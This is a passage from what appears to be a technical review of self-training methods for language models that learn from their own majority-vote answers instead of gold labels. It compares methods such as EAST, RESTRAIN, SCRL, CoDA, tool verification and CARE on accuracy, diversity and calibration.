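Balancing the data can also distort calibration, because the balanced data no longer reflects how often the model is right. After CalibSFT alone, Qwen3-8B got 94.6% of GSM8K questions right, but its calibration error rose from 3 to 31 percentage points. Nearly all of that must be underconfidence, since a model with so few wrong answers can't be overconfident by much. Balancing is a likely cause, though the change from harder training questions to easy test questions may have contributed. Reinforcement learning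 with Damani and colleagues' reward brought the error back to 3 points.

A developer who isn't planning a reinforcement learning stage could weight the examples to restore the original proportions, as King and Zeng do for rare events. But full weighting would also undo the balance, so the developer has to choose between a wider range of confidence figures and an accurate average.

### The methods side by side

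The scores below come from different models and questions, so they can be compared only within a row. Apart from Cacioli's experiment, the closest thing to a filtered baseline is the run in the CalibSFT paper that trained confidence only on correct responses.

| Method | What learns | Wrong-majority items | Gold answers needed? | Compared with | AUROC, comparison → method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
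| No filter (Cacioli) | Answer and confidence | Kept, with low targets | Yes | Modal-answer filter | 0.509 → 0.774 |
| Loss on confidence only (Jang and colleagues) | Confidence | Kept, with low targets | Yes | Original Llama 3.2 3B | 0.506 → 0.813 |
| Tokenized Brier score (*ConfTuner*) | Confidence | Kept; wrong responses lower confidence | Yes | Original Llama 3.1 8B | 0.592 → 0.674 |
| CalibSFT (*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*) | Confidence on all responses, answers on right ones | Kept, then balanced by target | Yes | Original Qwen3-8B | 0.719 → 0.799 |
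| Scoring-rule reward (Damani and colleagues) | Reasoning, answer and confidence | Kept; confident errors lose reward | Yes | Reward for correctness only | 0.50 → 0.69 |
| Predicted answer distribution (Phillips and colleagues) | Separate small model | Can stay, with no correction | No | Repeated sampling | Described as competitive |
| CogAlign (Li and colleagues) | Answer and confidence | Kept; target depends on spread | Yes | Sample accuracy as target, Llama 3 8B | 0.614 → 0.642 |
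| Repair after accuracy training (Xie and colleagues) | Right answers, and judgements of right and wrong ones | Wrong answers used only for judgements | Yes | More reinforcement learning | 0.809 → 0.879 |

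## What can replace the filter when a model is trained to answer?

The best replacement depends on whether the developer has gold answers. If every question has one, the developer can keep any question the model sometimes gets right, and give more weight to those where its answers disagree. The modal-answer filter requires gold answers, so a developer without them has to make better use of the majority vote among the model's own answers. Several recent methods do this by softening the vote, ignoring it when it is weak, or learning from samples with less common answers. They usually beat plain majority voting, and some perform nearly as well as training on gold answers.

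None of these methods can reliably recognise a wrong answer that the model gives consistently. That takes outside information, such as gold answers for a few well-chosen questions or a tool that checks the work.

### Weighting questions by disagreement

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) built on the answer-level filter in *Entropy-Based Adaptive Weighting for Self-Training*. They drew 128 samples per question, dropped the questions with no right sample, and fine-tuned the model on one right sample from each of the rest. Questions whose majority answer is wrong therefore stay in the data if the model got them right at least once.

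Their method, EAST, then weights each question by the entropy of its answers,

h = −Σⱼ pⱼ ln pⱼ,

where pⱼ is the share of samples that gave answer j. The weight of question i among N questions is

wᵢ = N × hᵢᵃ ÷ Σₖ hₖᵃ.

The weights average 1, and a larger exponent a favours disagreement more strongly.

In the invented set of four questions, the Canberra question drops out because none of its samples is right. The answers to the tungsten question split 50%, 30% and 20%, for an entropy of 1.03. The entropy is 1.09 for the Suez Canal question and 0 for the Paris question, so the average over the three remaining questions is 0.706. With a = 1, the tungsten question gets a weight of 1.03 ÷ 0.706 = 1.46. The model trains on "tungsten" with about one and a half times the usual strength, whereas the modal-answer filter would have dropped the question.

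EAST gives much less weight to confident errors. If the one "Melbourne" sample had been "Canberra", that question would stay in the data with a weight of only 0.53. Wang, Deng and colleagues also tried giving the most weight to questions with a dominant wrong answer, and this did worst of the three weightings they compared.

The gains from EAST are small:

| Model and test | Before training | Equal weights | EAST |
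|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, GSM8K | 46.2% | 50.1% | 51.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, MATH | 28.5% | 28.4% | 29.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 82.8% | 85.0% | 86.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 50.4% | 50.0% | 51.2% |

They may also be partly luck, because the researchers tried more than a dozen exponents and the 1B scores in the table are the best they found on the test questions. Two negative exponents, which favour questions where the model's answers agree, also beat equal weights on GSM8K, with 50.6% and 50.8%.

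### Softening or withholding a weak vote

Without gold answers, the usual starting point is TTRL, the method from Zuo and colleagues that rewards every sample matching the majority vote. It has an awkward property when the vote is weak. If a fraction f of the samples match the label, GRPO gives each of them an advantage of

√((1 − f) ÷ f).

Each winning sample gets a weight of 0.33 when 90% of the samples agree but 2 when only 20% do, so training reinforces each winning sample most strongly when the vote is least reliable. In *What If Consensus Lies?*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) identify this as a way for wrong labels to come to dominate training.

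*RESTRAIN* (Yu, Su and colleagues, 2026) softens the vote in three ways. It draws 16 samples per question and treats every distinct answer as a possible label, whose weight rises with its vote share along a bell curve. If the leading answer has fewer than three votes, training makes all 16 samples less likely. Each question also gets a fixed weight that depends on how strongly the original model's answers to it agreed with one another.

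On the tungsten question, the standard formula for a bell curve with their settings gives tantalum 48% of the label weight, tungsten 30% and rhenium 22%. Summing the advantages under all three labels gives +0.18 for tantalum and −0.14 for tungsten, versus +1 and −1 under a plain vote. The model still moves in the wrong direction, but much more slowly.

Yu and colleagues used RESTRAIN to train Qwen3-4B-Base on 14,000 DAPO maths problems. The model's average over six benchmarks rose from 38.0% to 51.0%, compared with 42.2% with TTRL and 51.4% with gold answers. RESTRAIN came close to gold answers largely because of the science and maths questions in MMLU, where it scored 80.9% and training with gold answers scored 73.7%. On the four maths benchmarks alone, the averages were 40.0% for TTRL, 46.1% for RESTRAIN and 49.0% for gold answers.

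The method is also sensitive to its settings. Halving the width of the bell curve cut the six-benchmark average from 51.0% to 42.2%, and doubling it cut the average to 37.0%. Changing the three-vote threshold to two or five votes lowered the average by about 8 points. With its original settings, the method also beat TTRL on other models and datasets, so the settings carry over to some extent. But a developer with no gold answers would have trouble noticing a bad setting.

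Yan and colleagues' method, SCRL, rewards the leading answer only if it has at least 37.5% of the samples and leads the runner-up by more than 12.5 percentage points. Otherwise it labels no answer as correct. It also penalises answers that are probably wrong, meaning those that have under 12.5% of the samples and that the model wrote with at least average uncertainty, measured by the entropy of its next-token probabilities.

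The penalty works because it is easier to spot a wrong answer than a right one. If eight samples give eight different answers, at most one is right, so labeling any one of them wrong is probably correct. In a run on AMC problems, the negative labels were almost always correct.

With 32 samples per question, Qwen2.5-3B averaged 34.7% over five benchmarks when trained with SCRL and 33.1% with TTRL. On the 2025 AIME, it scored 8.4% with SCRL and 2.6% with TTRL, but removing SCRL's negative labels cut its score to 1.2%. The gain was larger for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which averaged 49.3% with SCRL and 41.6% with TTRL, but most of it came from one benchmark, Minerva, on which TTRL's training broke down. Without Minerva, the model averaged 51.2% with SCRL and 48.4% with TTRL.

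Withholding labels can also hurt performance. The 3B model scored lower on Minerva with SCRL than with TTRL, by 2.1 points with 32 samples and 4.0 with 64. Answers to Minerva's physics problems can be rounded or written in several ways, which splits the vote for a right answer. Yan and colleagues think the model often failed to reach the threshold and so got too little positive feedback.

### Learning from the samples that lost

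Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation without Any Supervision*, use the vote to produce a worked solution instead of a reward. Their method, U-OPSD, has four steps:

1. The model answers a question several times, and the most common answer wins.
2. The method skips the question if fewer than half of the samples agree, or if no valid answer disagrees with the winner.
3. A frozen copy of the model sees the longest solution that reached the winning answer.
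4. The model trains on the samples that reached other answers. At each token, it learns to match the next-token probabilities of the copy that has seen the solution.

This gives the model feedback on every token, whereas a reward gives one score for the whole response. With Qwen3's thinking mode off, the average over five maths benchmarks rose by 8.5 points for the 4B model and 10.7 for the 8B, which was 3.2 and 2.3 points better than a similar method that showed the copy a gold solution. The model may learn more easily from its own solutions because they are closer to how it already writes, but the difference could also come from training only on samples that disagree.

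With thinking mode on, the gains were only about 2 points. This kind of self-distillation made models stop expressing doubt in Kim and colleagues' experiments, so even a small gain in accuracy is encouraging. However, the scores come from the best of several checkpoints, which could hide a later decline.

The largest risk is that the majority answer is wrong. According to the model card for *qwen3 8b non thinking*, one of the trained models, the vote "can be confidently wrong" and the 50% threshold doesn't guarantee a correct label.

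Guo, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Consensus and Disagreement*, try to limit this risk with a similar method called CoDA. CoDA also shows a copy of the model a solution that won the vote, but it adds a mild penalty that makes samples with losing answers less likely. The penalty raised the average over five maths benchmarks from 53.7% to 54.6% for Qwen3-4B and from 34.4% to 36.1% for Qwen3-1.7B.

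However, this seems unlikely to correct a wrong majority, because any right answers would then be in the minority and the penalty would apply to them too. Guo and colleagues recognise this and keep the penalty small.

The CoDA paper also has one of the few comparisons with gold-filtered self-training, in which each model is fine-tuned on its own solutions after the wrong ones are removed. This baseline averaged 53.4% for the 4B model and 31.7% for the 1.7B model. CoDA scored 1.1 and 4.4 points higher without using gold answers. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the filter, because the baseline trains the model to copy whole solutions, while CoDA trains it to match probabilities token by token. It does suggest that how a model learns from its samples can matter more than whether every sample is right.

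### Judging the reasoning as well as the answer

All the methods so far judge a solution by its final answer, so they can reward a lucky guess as much as sound reasoning.

Jang, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Training Large Language Models with Confident Reasoning*, have the model judge its own reasoning. Their method, CORE-PO, samples five solutions per question and asks the model whether each chain of reasoning is correct. The probability of the reply "true" is the confidence in the reasoning, C(r). A similar question gives the confidence in the answer, C(a), and the score of a solution is

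C(r) × C(a).

Training then makes higher-scoring solutions more likely than lower-scoring ones. It needs no gold answers or majority vote, so items whose majority answer is wrong stay in the data.

The table shows average accuracy on GSM8K, GPQA, hard MATH problems and ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

| Model | Before training | Preferring majority answers | CORE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
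| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 57.6% | 58.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.8% | 66.5% | 67.7% |

The advantage over voting came mostly from the two multiple-choice tests, where lucky guesses are common. On the hard MATH problems, voting did as well or slightly better.

Jang, Jang and colleagues trained Llama to prefer solutions to ARC-Challenge questions that ended in the gold answer. The trained model got 87.4% of test answers right, but OpenAI's o4-mini judged only 73.6% of its reasoning to be correct. Adding confidence in the reasoning raised these figures to 88.3% and 81.9%. Filtering by gold answers evidently leaves a lot of bad reasoning in the training data, and the modal-answer filter would have the same weakness.

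### Why the vote cannot expose a confident error

The four invented questions show what the vote-based methods have in common.

| Question and votes | RESTRAIN | SCRL | U-OPSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris ×10 (right) | No change | No change | Skips |
| 1869 ×4 (right), 1859 ×3, 1871 ×3 | Weakly favours 1869 | Rewards no answer as correct | Skips |
| Tantalum ×5, tungsten ×3 (right), rhenium ×2 | Weakly favours tantalum | Rewards tantalum | Teaches tantalum |
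| Sydney ×9, Melbourne ×1 (both wrong) | Favours Sydney | Rewards Sydney | Teaches Sydney |

SCRL and U-OPSD reinforce both wrong majorities but do not reinforce the one right answer, because it lacks strong support. These questions are not typical, since majority answers in Yu and colleagues' tests on DAPO were steadily more accurate as the majority grew. But the thresholds only protect against wrong majorities that are weak.

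No threshold would fix this. Suppose the model gives the right answer to another question nine times out of ten, the same share of votes that "Sydney" got. A rule based only on votes can't distinguish the two cases, so a threshold strict enough to reject "Sydney" would reject the right answer too.

Other internal signals could help separate the two. SCRL uses token entropy, CORE-PO uses the model's evaluation of its own reasoning, and Cacioli's probes used hidden states. But the probes learned from gold answers, and a model that confidently gives Sydney as the capital will probably rate reasoning for that answer highly. Without outside information, a developer can't tell whether such a signal tracks correctness or only the model's confidence.

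### Checking the work with a tool

For some subjects, a program can supply the missing information. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* uses a second language model to turn each solution into a short Python program, run it and compare the output with the solution's answer. A solution whose answer matches gets extra votes, five in the best-performing setting, and every other solution gets one. The answer with the most votes becomes the label, so every question stays in training.

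A maths problem might have the same 5–3–2 split as the tungsten question. If two of the three right samples and one of the five wrong ones pass the check, the right answer wins 11 votes to 9. If two of those five pass instead, the right answer loses 13 votes to 11.

Such mistakes are common. With one of the tested models, the checker was right about only 73% of samples. This is why extra votes worked better than discarding every sample that failed.

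The method beat TTRL in all 15 combinations of five models and three maths benchmarks, with average gains of 1.5 to 2.9 points per model. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 20.8% on the 2024 AIME, up from 15.8% with TTRL. With a checker and 16 samples, it scored 20.0% and used 60% fewer tokens than TTRL with 64 samples.

The gain was far larger on logic puzzles about knights who always tell the truth and knaves who always lie, where a solver can test a solution exactly. Accuracy was 52.1% before training, 48.6% after TTRL and 78.5% with the solver.

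The quality of the checker matters a lot, since a very weak one made the labels less stable than a plain vote did. A Python program also can't work out a fact like the capital of Australia, so factual questions would need a different tool, such as a search of reliable documents.

### Buying gold answers for a fifth of the questions

Where no tool exists, a developer can pay people to answer some of the questions. Wang, Lu and colleagues, whose masking experiment showed that wrong majorities cause collapse, also worked out which questions are worth paying for. They measure how much a gold answer would change the training signal:

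gap = √(Σᵢ (Aᵢ − Ãᵢ)²),

where Aᵢ is the advantage of sample i with the gold answer and Ãᵢ is its advantage with the majority vote.

When the vote is correct, the gap is zero and a gold answer would add nothing. The gap is 5.75 for the tungsten question but only 3.16 for the Canberra question, which has no correct sample to reward. If all ten samples had been "Sydney", the gap would also be zero.

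Nobody can calculate the gap before buying the gold answer, so the paper's method, CARE, predicts it in two stages. First, a small classifier estimates whether the majority vote is right, using the model's hidden states, the spread of answers and the length of the responses. CARE keeps the majority labels for the questions that look most reliable, giving them less weight where the classifier is less sure. A second classifier then predicts the gap for the rest. CARE buys gold answers for the questions with the largest predicted gaps and drops the others. It keeps training both classifiers on the answers it buys.

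The table gives average accuracy on six maths benchmarks, with a budget of 20% of the gold answers for the two middle columns.

| Model | Majority labels | Gold answers for a random 20% | CARE | All gold answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 23.18% | 22.86% | 25.67% | 26.69% |
| Qwen3-4B | 32.03% | 32.15% | 37.07% | 41.14% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.52% | 35.46% | 43.59% | 44.59% |

CARE closed 55% of the gap between training on majority labels and training on gold answers for the 4B model, and 88% for the 8B. Getting gold answers for randomly chosen questions did not help, because the remaining questions kept their majority labels and the wrong labels still caused collapse.

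Dropping doubtful questions seems to be as important as choosing questions well. Wang, Lu and colleagues also tried selecting questions by the true gap, which required looking at every gold answer, and kept majority labels for the rest. This scored only 34.95% on the 4B model, less than CARE with its imperfect predictions. CARE still filters out many wrong-majority items, but it recovers those most useful for training.

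### Effects on diversity and calibration

Most of these studies measure success mainly by accuracy, which can hide a loss of diversity. A model can give its most common answer more often but lose the ability to find others.

Yan and colleagues tested for this with pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 samples is right. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on the 2025 AIME and tested it on AMC problems. Pass@16 was 67.5% before training, 54.2% after TTRL and 60.2% after SCRL, although both methods improved the accuracy of single answers. SCRL reduced diversity less than TTRL did.

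Yu and colleagues reported a related measure, the accuracy of the majority vote after training. For an 8B model on MATH-500, it rose from 64.4% to 67.4% with TTRL and to 74.8% with RESTRAIN, so RESTRAIN did more than make the model repeat its existing majority answers. The main results for EAST, U-OPSD, CoDA and CARE cover only accuracy, and those for tool verification add only its variation between runs.

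Calibration gets even less attention. One exception is *Neuron-Aware Data Selection for Annotation-Free LLM Self-Distillation*, which proposes choosing training data based on the model's internal activity and reports that reinforcement learning on the model's own majority labels "inflates calibration error".

Jang, Jang and colleagues did not report calibration error, but their figures suggest a similar problem with CORE-PO. On ARC-Challenge, Llama's average confidence in its reasoning rose from 84% to 95%, while the share of reasoning that o4-mini judged correct rose only from 79.2% to 81.5%, so the gap grew from about 5 points to more than 13.
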